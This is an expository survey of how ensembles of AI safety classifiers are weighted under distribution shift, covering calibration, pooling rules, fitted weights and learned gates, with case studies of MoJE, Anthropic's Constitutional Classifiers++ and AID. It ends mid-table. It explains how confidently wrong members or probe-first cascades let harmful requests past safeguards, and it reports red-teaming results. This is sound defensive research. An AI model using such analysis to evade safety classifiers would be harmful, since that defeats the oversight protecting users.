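# Weighting ensembles of safety classifiers under distribution shift

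## Safety classifiers, ensembles and distribution shift

A safety classifier is a model that scores an input as safe or unsafe. The input may be a chatbot prompt, a chatbot's response, or a sensor reading such as a frame from a car's camera. Developers often run several classifiers with different training data and weaknesses as an ensemble, which needs a rule for how much weight each one gets. The rule matters most under distribution shift, when the inputs or labels in deployment differ from those in the training data. A classifier that did well on its own test set can then make wrong predictions with high confidence. Researchers try to set the weights so that, on each input, the classifiers likely to be right outweigh the rest.

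### What a classifier takes in and returns

Most of the recent safety classifiers for text are guard models, which are built on a language model. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, has the usual design (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). It is a seven-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to read a text with four parts: a numbered list of forbidden categories with guidelines for each, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation itself, and the format of the answer. The model returns "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated.

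The word a guard model generates gives only a yes or a no. The model also assigns a probability to every possible next token, so developers take the probability that the first token is "unsafe" as the score, P(unsafe). *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guard models in a local linguistic context, also takes its scores from the first token. OpenAI's moderation API instead returns one probability per category, and Inan and colleagues used the highest as the overall score. Microsoft's Azure service returns a severity from 0 to 6 and no probability. To combine such classifiers in an ensemble, developers have to convert their outputs to one scale before weighting them.

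A threshold turns the score into an action. With a threshold of 0.5, the system blocks an input when P(unsafe) is at least 0.5 and lets it through otherwise. It can then make two kinds of error: a false alarm blocks a safe input, and a miss lets an unsafe one through. Suppose a miss costs $C_M$ and a false alarm costs $C_F$. If the score $p$ is a trustworthy probability, blocking is the cheaper choice whenever $p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F$, and so the best threshold is

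$$t = \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

Equal costs give 0.5. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 0.1.

How much misses and false alarms matter depends on the product. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, consumer chat and creative tools can tolerate a few misses but lose users to false alarms, while in clinical tools or child safety a single miss can be unacceptable. Some guard models raise false alarms often. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran 13 guard models on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard, one of the most accurate models in the rest of their comparison, flagged about 23% of these prompts, and Granite Guardian 2B flagged 72%. ShieldGemma 27B flagged only 2%, but at the same threshold it did poorly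 on the datasets that also contain unsafe inputs.

Five measures recur in this literature. Recall is the share of unsafe inputs that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of safe inputs that it lets through. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are unsafe. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) covers all thresholds and so measures how well the scores rank unsafe inputs above safe ones. Its value is 1 for a perfect ranking. AUPRC is hard to compare between datasets because its value for random scores is roughly the share of unsafe inputs in the test set.

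### Committees and mixtures of experts

Each classifier in an ensemble is a member. In a committee, every member scores the input and a rule combines the scores. The simplest rule is a weighted average,

$$p(x) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(x),$$

where $p_i(x)$ is member $i$'s P(unsafe) for the input $x$, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Here the weights stay the same from one input to the next. A mixture of experts replaces each $w_i$ with $g_i(x)$, the output of a gate: a function that takes the input and returns the members' weights for that input alone. (The same name covers a design inside many large language models, where a gate routes tokens among sub-networks. In a safety ensemble the experts are whole classifiers.)

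Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, gave the gate a form that is still standard. It computes a number $s_i$ for each member and turns these numbers into weights with the softmax function,

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

which keeps every weight positive and makes them sum to one. They trained the gate and the members together. On each training example, the member that best accounted for the right answer received most of the correction, so the members came to specialise. In one demonstration, the networks had to identify an object on a simulated retina or else report its location, and different members took over the two tasks. The gate had an easy job there, because its input was a label that named the task. A safety gate usually gets no label such as "this prompt is in a language that member A has never seen" and has to infer as much from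 the prompt.

A hard gate gives one member all the weight. This saves computation because only the chosen member has to run, but no other member can correct a bad choice.

### Three kinds of shift

A safety classifier takes an input $x$ and predicts its label $y$, safe or unsafe. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) categorized the ways the joint distribution of $x$ and $y$ can change between training and use in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. Three of these matter for safety classifiers.

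The introductory article *Dataset Shifts* defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, that leaves the right label for any given input, $P(y \mid x)$, unchanged. This is probably the best-known kind of shift. A request for help with a crime is just as harmful in a new language, but a classifier may not be able to recognise the harm. All of Llama Guard's fine-tuning data and most of its pretraining data were in English, and Inan and colleagues did not guarantee adequate performance in other languages. Classifiers can sometimes handle unfamiliar inputs. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) withheld whole risk topics from training in one experiment, and the classifier still recognised most of them as unsafe. Accuracy dropped notably only on copyright violations, to 62.2%.

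The share of unsafe inputs may change instead. In this case $P(y)$ changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The share varies widely between public test sets. About 7% of prompts are toxic in ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a public chatbot, while 44% (200 of 450) are unsafe in XSTest, which researchers wrote by hand. Among 1,000 prompts with XSTest's mix, a hypothetical classifier with recall and specificity of 0.9 would flag 400 unsafe and 56 safe prompts, for a precision of 88%. With ToxicChat's mix, it would flag 63 unsafe and 93 safe prompts, and its precision would fall to 40% even though its recall and specificity were unchanged.

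This kind of shift also distorts the score. Suppose P(unsafe) = 0.70 is a correct probability on data that are half unsafe. The odds are 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. If only 7% of inputs in use are unsafe, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 0.07/0.93, giving new odds of about 0.18, or a probability of about 0.15. An input that was above the 0.5 threshold should now be well below it. The correction is easy if the new share of unsafe inputs is known, but Lek and colleagues compared all their models at 0.5 because developers often do not know it.

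Finally, the meaning of "unsafe" may change, so that the same text gets a different label and $P(y \mid x)$ shifts. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark ambiguous cases as "Needs Caution". Their test set holds 639 unsafe items, 412 safe ones and 148 ambiguous ones. Under a permissive policy, which treats the ambiguous items as safe, 53% of the set counts as unsafe; under a defensive policy, which treats them as unsafe, 66% does. The researchers fine-tuned one version of Llama Guard on each policy. The two versions ranked inputs almost equally well on every test set, but the defensive version had a higher F1 on the AEGIS test set (0.85 against 0.76) and a lower one on OpenAI's (0.68 against 0.77). This kind of shift may not change the inputs at all, so detecting it requires checking new labels or the policy.

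Moving a classifier from a test set to live traffic can bring all three changes at once.

### Degraded inputs and unfamiliar inputs

A degraded input is a familiar kind of input that has been damaged, such as a blurred camera frame, a truncated message or a speech transcript full of errors. An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), input is unlike the data a given member was trained on, but it may be clean. Damage destroys evidence, so if every member reads the same garbled transcript, no weighting can recover the missing words. A member with a separate source, such as the original audio, can help. A clean but unfamiliar input still contains all the evidence, so the ensemble needs a member that can use it.

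"OOD" therefore describes a relation between an input and a member of the ensemble. A prompt in Swahili may be OOD for a classifier trained on English but in-distribution for a multilingual one. This is largely why ensembles can help under shift. If an input is OOD for only one member, the system can shift weight to the others, but if it is OOD for all of them, there may be no suitable member to shift weight to.

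### The best member depends on the data

Benchmarks do not show any one classifier to be the most accurate everywhere, so weighting several can be worthwhile. Ghosh and colleagues compared several classifiers on three test sets in April 2024. They ran the tests themselves, except that they took the two commercial APIs' figures on OpenAI's set and ToxicChat from Inan and colleagues.

| AUPRC | OpenAI's test set | ToxicChat | AEGIS test set |
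|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 0.856 | 0.588 | 0.895 |
| Perspective API (Google) | 0.787 | 0.532 | 0.860 |
| Llama Guard | 0.845 | 0.664 | 0.930 |
| Llama Guard, permissive fine-tune | 0.847 | 0.703 | 0.941 |
| Llama Guard, defensive fine-tune | 0.844 | 0.699 | 0.941 |

OpenAI's API scored highest on OpenAI's own test set, whose prompts resemble the API's training data, but scored below every version of Llama Guard on the other two. The share of unsafe prompts in a test set affects AUPRC, so it is safer to compare models on the same test set than to interpret the API's drop from 0.856 to 0.588 across sets. The API's lead on OpenAI's set was also small. When Inan and colleagues added two to four examples per category to Llama Guard's instructions, its AUPRC on that set rose to 0.872, above the API's 0.856.

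Newer models show the same pattern more sharply. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 8B was slightly ahead of Qwen3Guard 4B on OpenAI's set, with an AUPRC of 0.873 against 0.864, but far behind on ToxicChat, at 0.579 against 0.905. At the fixed threshold of 0.5, each model was clearly ahead on one set. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.791 against 0.683 on OpenAI's set, and 0.540 against 0.690 on ToxicChat. Across the six datasets with both safe and unsafe items, five different models had the highest AUPRC at least once, although some of the margins were tiny and one of the five was the researchers' own model.

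A single set of weights tuned on one of these datasets could easily favour the wrong classifier on another. Prompts in deployment aren't labelled with the dataset they resemble, so the system needs some other signal of which classifier is reliable for each prompt.

### Confidence and calibration

An obvious sign is the member's confidence, the probability it assigns to the label it predicts. For a classifier with two labels, this is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors for braking decisions when the network that detects obstructions is not confident. This advice is sound only if the network is wrong more often when its confidence is low.

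Weighting classifiers by confidence requires calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Calibration is not the same as accuracy. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated even if it returns the same number for every input, provided that number is the overall frequency. On ToxicChat, a classifier that gave every prompt P(unsafe) = 0.07 would be calibrated but would never catch an unsafe prompt. A scheme that rewarded confidence would still give it a large weight, because its confidence would always be 0.93.

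The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the fraction of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their mean confidence. Suppose 80 of 100 predictions fall in the upper bin with a mean confidence of 0.95, and 68 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.85. The other 20 fall in the lower bin with a mean confidence of 0.60, and 15 are right, an accuracy of 0.75. Then

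$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.11.$$

In this example the classifier is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one. The total error doesn't distinguish between the two, a limitation that *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) addresses. The measured error also depends on the choice of bins. With all 100 predictions in a single bin, mean confidence is 0.88 and accuracy is 0.83, so the measured error shrinks to 0.05 because the two gaps partly cancel. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that binning can make a classifier look better calibrated than it is, but never worse.

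Distribution shift also makes ensembles difficult to recalibrate, because the standard methods fit a correction on held-out data and assume, as Guo and colleagues state, that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. A low ECE on English prompts therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on prompts in another language.

### A running example

The example below uses invented numbers to compare the methods. A user writes a harmful request in a language that members B and C were trained on but member A was not. The request is OOD for A but not degraded, because it is clearly written. The threshold is 0.5.

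| Member | P(unsafe) | Label at 0.5 | Confidence in that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | safe | 0.98 |
| B | 0.90 | unsafe | 0.90 |
| C | 0.70 | unsafe | 0.70 |

The right answer is "unsafe". A is the only member that gets it wrong, and it has the highest confidence of the three.

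## Combining scores with fixed weights

With fixed weights, member A in the running example keeps the same weight even though it was never trained on the language of the request. Whether the system catches the request therefore depends on how the combining rule handles one confident wrong score among three. Each member has a weight of 1/3 in the calculations below unless otherwise stated.

### Majority vote and maximum

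In a majority vote, each member first turns its score into a label. With a threshold $t$ and weights that sum to one, the ensemble flags the input if

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[p_i(x) \ge t] > \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if member $i$'s score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. B and C outvote A, so the ensemble flags the request.

Voting helps if the members are usually right and err on different inputs. If three members each err independently on 10% of inputs, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. If they all err on the same inputs, the majority is wrong on 10%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives reasons to expect shared errors among safeguards built around the same language model.

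Each member gets one vote regardless of its confidence, which limits the influence of a badly wrong member but also of a confident member that is right. If C's score were 0.45 instead of 0.70, the ensemble would let the request through, even with B at 0.90. For an odd number of equally weighted members, a vote gives the same decision as the median score, which is 0.70 with C's original score. According to *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), forecasters have turned to medians and trimmed averages for a similar reason, because extreme forecasts affect them less than they affect a plain average.

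The maximum rule takes the highest score, $p(x) = \max_i p_i(x)$, which is 0.90 in the example. It suits ensembles whose members each cover a different kind of harm and rarely raise false alarms. If one member confidently scores a harmful input as safe, another can still catch it, but a single member that confidently scores a safe input as unsafe decides the outcome alone. False alarms also accumulate. If three members each independently flag 5% of safe inputs, the maximum flags about 14% of them.

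### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The linear pool is the previous section's weighted average of probabilities, $p(x) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(x)$. In the example it gives (0.02 + 0.90 + 0.70)/3 = 0.54, just enough to flag the request. The formula is exact if one member is trustworthy on each input and $w_i$ is the probability that member $i$ is the trustworthy one. Changing one member's score moves the pool by at most that member's weight. If A returned 0 instead of 0.02, the pool would only fall to 0.53.

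The logarithmic pool averages log-odds instead:

$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = \sum_i w_i \ln\frac{p_i(x)}{1-p_i(x)}.$$

The log-odds of A, B and C are −3.89, 2.20 and 0.85. Their average is −0.28, which corresponds to a probability of 0.43, so the system lets the request through. This rule treats log-odds as a measure of evidence and relies on each member's score reflecting the right amount of it. Log-odds have no lower or upper limit, so one member's score can outweigh those of any number of others. If A's score fell from 0.02 to 0.0001, the pooled probability would drop from 0.43 to 0.11.

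The noisy-or rule comes from a different picture, in which each member is an independent detector and one genuine detection is enough. The probability of at least one is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, or 0.971 in the example. On its own this number can only rise as the ensemble grows. The normalised version therefore computes the same quantity for "safe" and divides:

$$p(x) = \frac{1-\prod_i (1-p_i)}{\bigl[1-\prod_i (1-p_i)\bigr] + \bigl[1-\prod_i p_i\bigr]}.$$

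The "safe" term is 0.987, and the result is 0.971/(0.971 + 0.987), or about 0.496. When at least one member is confident in each label, both terms are close to 1 and the result is close to 0.5. One badly wrong member can thus cancel several good ones, but it can't push the score much past 0.5. UNO, a system for combining sensors, also uses noisy-or.

| Rule | Combined score | Decision at 0.5 | Score if A returned 0.0001 |
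|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2 of 3 votes | flag | 2 of 3 votes |
| Maximum | 0.90 | flag | 0.90 |
| Linear pool | 0.54 | flag | 0.53 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.43 | let through | 0.11 |
| Normalised noisy-or | 0.496 | let through | 0.492 |

The three scores are the same in every row, so only the choice of rule determines whether the system catches the request. This example favours the maximum because the mistaken classifier errs towards "safe". But on a harmless prompt with scores of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.20, the maximum would raise a false alarm and the other four rules would not.

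### Logarithmic pooling needs calibrated members

The logarithmic pool did badly in the example, but there is a good case for it when the members are calibrated. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) consider two forecasters who give an event probabilities of 0.1% and 50%. The linear pool gives about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%. If the first forecaster is calibrated, a forecast of 0.1% reflects strong evidence against the event, while the second forecast is no evidence either way. A combined forecast of 25% would therefore discard most of the first forecaster's information.

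The second example has three possible outcomes. One forecaster has nearly ruled out the first outcome and the other has nearly ruled out the second, and each splits the remaining probability evenly between the other two. The logarithmic pool gives the third outcome 94.6%, while the linear pool gives it 50%.

If a logarithmic pool's weights sum to one, developers can also correct for a changed share of unsafe inputs either before or after pooling and get the same result. As the previous section explained, moving from data that are half unsafe to traffic that is 7% unsafe multiplies the odds that an input is unsafe by 0.07/0.93. In the running example, the logarithmic pool gives about 0.05 either way, while the linear pool gives 0.18 if developers correct each member first and 0.08 if they correct the pooled score.

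Neyman and Roughgarden also show that, without calibration, a pool's loss can exceed one of its forecasters' losses by any amount. Suppose a forecaster with weight $w$ of at least one half gives probability $e^{-T}$ to an event that then happens, while a second forecaster gives it one half. The pool's probability is roughly $e^{-wT}$, so its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, is about $wT$, which grows without limit as $T$ grows. The second forecaster's loss stays at ln 2, or about 0.69. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore had to assume calibration to prove that an algorithm can learn good weights. They later relaxed the assumption to let forecasters understate a probability by a bounded factor. A classifier that is confidently wrong about a new language may not meet even this weaker condition.

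One partial remedy is to limit how extreme a score may be. If the system raised every score below 0.05 to 0.05, the logarithmic pool in the running example would be 0.51 and the system would flag the request. But the limit would discard evidence whenever a member had good reason to be very confident.

Another remedy is to shrink an overconfident member's log-odds. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2004) derives a calibration coefficient for each expert, which is 1 if the expert is calibrated and below 1 if the expert is overconfident. If the experts err independently, these coefficients are the right weights for their log-odds, and they need not sum to one because independent evidence adds up. Suppose half of all inputs are unsafe. With all coefficients at 1, the log-odds in the running example add up to −0.85, a probability of 0.30. Lowering A's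 coefficient to 0.5 raises the probability to 0.75. However, each expert gets only one coefficient, estimated from past data. If A is well calibrated on English prompts and overconfident only in other languages, a coefficient fitted on English prompts will be close to 1.

### Averaging calibrated scores makes them underconfident

The linear pool is less sensitive to a confident error, but it has a calibration problem. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) showed that any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if at least two of them have positive weights.

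Averaging members' scores ignores the fact that their agreement is itself evidence. Suppose half of all prompts are unsafe, and two calibrated members each return either 0.8 or 0.2. They rely on different evidence, so their errors are independent. When both return 0.8, Bayes' rule multiplies their odds, 4 × 4 = 16, so the prompt is unsafe with probability 16/17, or 0.94, but the average is 0.80. When both return 0.2, the true probability is 0.06 and the average is 0.20.

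The result doesn't depend on independence. Let $y$ be 1 for unsafe inputs and 0 for safe ones. If a score $p$ is calibrated, its covariance with $y$ equals its own variance. For the pool $\bar p = w p_1 + (1-w)p_2$ of two calibrated scores, however,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar p, y) - \mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = w(1-w)\,\mathrm{Var}(p_1 - p_2).$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever the members sometimes disagree, so the pool can't be calibrated. The positive sign also means that the true frequency of unsafe inputs varies more than the pool does, so on the whole the pool stays too close to the middle. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, proved a general version that also covers forecasts of continuous quantities. They credit Hora with a 2004 proof for two density forecasts.

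Underconfidence matters at low thresholds. For example, a threshold of 0.1 is appropriate when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If both members return 0.2, their average is above this threshold, so the system blocks the prompt. But the true probability is 0.06, which is below the threshold, so the system should let the prompt through.

Ranjan and Gneiting's repair is to pass the average through a curve:

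$$p(x) = B_{\alpha,\beta}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\,p_i(x)\Bigr),$$

where $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution. Setting $\alpha=\beta=1$ gives back the linear pool. Larger equal values bend the curve into an S shape that pushes scores away from 0.5. In the example with two members, $\alpha=\beta=3$ turns 0.80 into 0.942 and 0.20 into 0.058, almost exactly the true probabilities. The curve always rises, so it never changes which of two inputs ranks higher. It improves the probabilities but can't correct a bad ranking.

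Gneiting and Ranjan tested this beta-transformed pool in a simulation with three calibrated forecasters of a continuous quantity, each with some private information. They fitted the combinations on 500 cases and tested them on another 500. Their measure of dispersion is about 0.083 for a neutral forecast and lower for one that is too spread out. The linear pool scored 0.066 and the beta-transformed pool 0.084. An uncalibrated average can still be worth using, since the linear pool had a better mean log score than any single forecaster (−1.92 against −1.99 for the best, where higher is better). The beta-transformed pool improved the score to −1.89.

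Averaging can even improve calibration if the members are overconfident. Suppose the two members return 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.8 and 0.2 but are still right only 80% of the time. When both return 0.95, the prompt is unsafe with probability 0.94, so their average of 0.95 is almost correct. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why linear pooling succeeds in practice, where forecasts are often overconfident. In this example, the members' overconfidence nearly cancels the underconfidence that averaging introduces, because the members are independent and the numbers are convenient. If the members always made the same mistakes, their agreement would add no evidence, and an average of 0.95 would be right only 80% of the time.

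### Fitting the weights

Developers can also learn the weights from data, a method called stacking. They run every member on a labelled validation set that none of them saw in training, because a member may look much more reliable on its own training examples than it is elsewhere. They then fit a small model that predicts the label from the members' scores. Kahn notes that for the logarithmic pool, the fit is ordinary logistic regression with the members' log-odds as inputs. For the linear pool, the weights must be non-negative and sum to one.

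Forecasters have an explicit formula for a closely related problem. If the members' errors have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error are

$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. When the errors are uncorrelated, each weight is proportional to one over that member's error variance. The derivation assumes unbiased forecasts and error variances that stay the same over time.

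That assumption fails in the running example. Suppose the validation set is in English, where A is the best member, with an error variance of 0.02 against 0.04 for B and C. If the errors are uncorrelated, the formula gives weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. These weights are correct for the validation set, but on the harmful request in the other language they give the most influence to A, the only member that can't recognise the harm. Compared with equal weights, they lower the linear pool's score from 0.54 to 0.41 and the logarithmic pool's from 0.43 to 0.23. The linear pool therefore misses a request that it would have caught with equal weights.

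Even without an obvious shift, fitted weights often do no better than equal ones. Wang and colleagues use the term "forecast combination puzzle" for the finding that simple averages often beat schemes that should be better in theory. One reason is that forecasters have to estimate $\Sigma$ from limited data, and errors in the estimate lead to errors in the weights, whereas equal weights require no estimation. In M4, a large forecasting competition, an equally weighted combination placed third for yearly series. Most of this evidence concerns forecasts of quantities such as economic growth, so it may not carry over fully to safety scores, but it makes equal weights a sensible baseline. Wang and colleagues also stress that simple averages need reasonably accurate members that differ from one another.

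### Fixed combinations in moderation systems

In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) built a stacked ensemble at Google on three existing safety classifiers. The classifiers' categories did not match, and the researchers trained a random forest on a small dataset labelled under their own policy. The forest takes 34 features from the classifiers' outputs and returns scores for four harms. It is more flexible than a weighted sum because the influence of one score can depend on the others, but it is also fixed after training.

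The first version of the ensemble inherited its members' biases. It relied heavily on two scores that were too high for harmless text about some racial groups, and it gave a hate score of 0.50 to a question about how to advise someone coming out as gay. The researchers then added copies of each text with the identity group changed and gave more weight to the groups on which the first version did worst. After retraining, the score for that question fell to 0.02. The variance of hate scores between otherwise identical texts fell by 66%, while AUPRC on the original test set dropped by 1.8%. The members had not changed, so the data used to fit the combination made a large difference. Sturman and colleagues warn that a significant update to any of the underlying classifiers may require retraining the ensemble.

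IBM's *MoJE* (Mixture of Jailbreak Experts; Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler rule. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. MoJE has four small classifiers trained on word counts, each with one jailbreak dataset and a shared collection of harmless prompts. Despite its name, it is a committee with no gate. If any score reaches 0.5, the output is the maximum score; otherwise it is the average. At a threshold of 0.5, the decisions are the same as under the maximum rule, but the output can jump. If three classifiers score 0, raising the fourth score from 0.49 to 0.50 raises the output from 0.12 to 0.50.

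On held-out prompts from the same datasets, MoJE had a recall of 90.4% and a precision of 96.6%. A single gradient-boosted model trained on all the data at once reached 88.0% and 97.1%, so the gain from combining members was small. The results on new datasets were much worse:

| Share of jailbreaks detected | AART | AttaQ | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoJE with its four original members | 7% | 0% | 0% |
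| MoJE after adding a member for each dataset | 94% | 60% | 47% |
| Llama Guard | 84% | 85% | 78% |

No set of weights could have fixed the original ensemble. Taking the maximum score already flags a prompt if any single member does, and on two of the datasets no member flagged any of the jailbreaks. Cornacchia and colleagues reasonably present the second row as evidence that MoJE is easy to extend. But the new members were trained on these datasets, so the figures no longer measure performance on unfamiliar attacks. The extra members also raised the false-alarm rate on XSTest's harmless prompts from 0% to 8.6%.

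Anthropic has tested a fixed combination on live traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One member is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal activations Claude computes anyway while it writes a response. The other is a separate guard model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system combines their log-odds, $z$, with fixed weights:

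$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

This is a logarithmic pool with nearly equal weights. In earlier experiments, the researchers compared pairs of classifiers on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by human testers. They set each threshold so that the system refused 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats, so the scores had to rank chats well but did not have to be calibrated probabilities. Fewer attacks succeeded against a probe combined with the guard model than against either alone or against a pair of guard models. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the test set itself, which usually overstates performance. The effect is probably small here, because equal weights did almost as well for the pairs that included a probe. The probe's scores were less correlated with the guard model's scores than a second guard model's were, which may be why adding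 the probe helped more.

The new system flagged 0.05% of queries during a month of production traffic in which the researchers recorded its decisions without enforcing them. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers had refused 0.38%. Testers then spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to break the new system. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The previous design had five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between one and two, so the test doesn't establish that the new system is harder to break. The reduction in computation is much clearer, since the new system uses about an eighth as much as the previous design.

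Most of that reduction comes from a first stage that uses less compute. The previous design screened every exchange with a smaller guard model, which accounted for about 77% of its total compute. The new system screens them with the probe, which uses almost none. Only exchanges with a probe score above a threshold, about 5.5% of the total, go on to the larger guard model and the weighted formula. The probe's score alone determines the result for the rest. If the probe gives a harmful exchange a score below the threshold, as it does with A in the running example, the guard model can't correct the error.

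## Gates learned from labelled examples

Unlike fixed weights, a gate can count A heavily on English prompts and lightly on the request in the running example, provided that something in the request's text indicates that A is likely to be wrong. The most direct way to build a gate is to train it on labelled examples, much as developers train the ensemble's members.

### Training a softmax gate

The standard recipe comes from Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. As before, softmax turns the gate's number $s_i(x)$ for each member into the weight $g_i(x)$. Training raises the probability that the ensemble as a whole assigns to the right label. Let $q_i$ be the probability that member $i$ assigns to the right label, which is $p_i$ for an unsafe input and $1-p_i$ for a safe one. For a classifier, the loss on one example is

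$$L = -\ln \sum_i g_i q_i,$$

and its derivative has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = g_i - h_i, \qquad h_i = \frac{g_i q_i}{\sum_j g_j q_j}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the fraction of the ensemble's probability for the right label that comes from member $i$. A training step raises $s_i$ if this fraction exceeds the member's current weight, and lowers it otherwise.

Suppose the gate is trained on the request from the running example, and the weights start at 1/3 each. The right label is "unsafe", so the $q_i$ are 0.02, 0.90 and 0.70, and the fractions are 0.01, 0.56 and 0.43. The step lowers A's number (derivative 0.32) and raises B's (−0.22) and C's (−0.10). Because the gate computes its numbers from features of the text, the same step also lowers A's weight on other texts with similar features.

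If developers train the members together with the gate, each member's correction on an example is proportional to $h_i$, which makes the members specialise. Developers can instead freeze the members and train only the gate. This suits safety ensembles, whose members are often products, such as commercial APIs, that the developer can't retrain. As with stacking, the gate then needs labelled data that the members were not trained on.

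### Adaptive Integration of Detectors

Wang, in *AID*, a written exam report from the University of Minnesota, applies a softmax gate to frozen text classifiers. The eight members each detect one kind of unsafe text. Six correspond to labels in a collection of Wikipedia comments (such as "threat" and "insult") and two to labels in a collection of tweets ("hate" and "offensive"). A user chooses which kinds count as unsafe, and the gate learns weights for that choice. The ensemble's score is $s(x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\,s_k(x)$, with

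$$w_k(x) = \frac{\exp\{-\theta_k^{\top} h_k(x)\}}{\sum_j \exp\{-\theta_j^{\top} h_j(x)\}}.$$

In this formula, $h_k(x)$ is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content of the text, and $\theta_k$ is a vector of trainable parameters. The embeddings come from SBERT, a public sentence-embedding model. The parameters start at zero, so training begins with equal weights.

The members' scores need not be probabilities, so Wang trains the gate for ranking instead. The measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random unsafe input scores higher than a random safe one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. A loss that compares every unsafe example in a batch with every safe one is expensive, because the work grows with the square of the batch size. AID minimises a cheaper quantity:

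$$L = (m_{\text{safe}} + \sigma_{\text{safe}}) - (m_{\text{unsafe}} - \sigma_{\text{unsafe}}),$$

where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in each group. The loss falls as the two groups move apart and as the scores within each group become less spread out.

A theorem supports the use of a weighted sum. Suppose that safe inputs have density $p_0$, and that an unsafe input comes from source $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and then has density $p_k$. If the source were known, the best score would be the log-likelihood ratio $\ln p_k(x) - \ln p_0(x)$. The source is unknown, so Wang looks for the estimate of this score with the smallest expected squared error. That estimate is always the conditional mean, which here is

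$$s^*(x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\ln p_k(x) - \ln p_0(x), \qquad w_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k p_k(x)}{\sum_j \pi_j p_j(x)}.$$

The optimal weight is thus the posterior probability that the input came from source $k$, given that it is unsafe.

Wang says this result shows that linear aggregation can be AUC-optimal, but the theorem covers only squared error. The best ranking comes from the likelihood ratio for the whole mixture, $\ln\sum_k \pi_k p_k(x) - \ln p_0(x)$. If the $K$ sources are equally common, this equals $s^*(x)$ plus the entropy of the weights minus $\ln K$. The two scores differ by at most $\ln K$, and where one source is nearly certain, they differ only by a constant. The weighted sum should therefore rank inputs almost as well as the ideal score when the sources are easy to tell apart.

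Wang tested AID on twelve tasks, eight with one kind of unsafe text and four with an equal mix of two kinds. For each task, Wang trained the gate on 2,000 labelled sentences. AID's AUC exceeded the best single member's by 0.07 to 0.21 (median 0.12). The table shows the four mixed tasks and a second experiment in which Wang replaced the members with a different type of classifier.

| AUC | Best member | Plain average | AID | Plain average, second type | AID, second type |
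|---|---|---|---|---|---|
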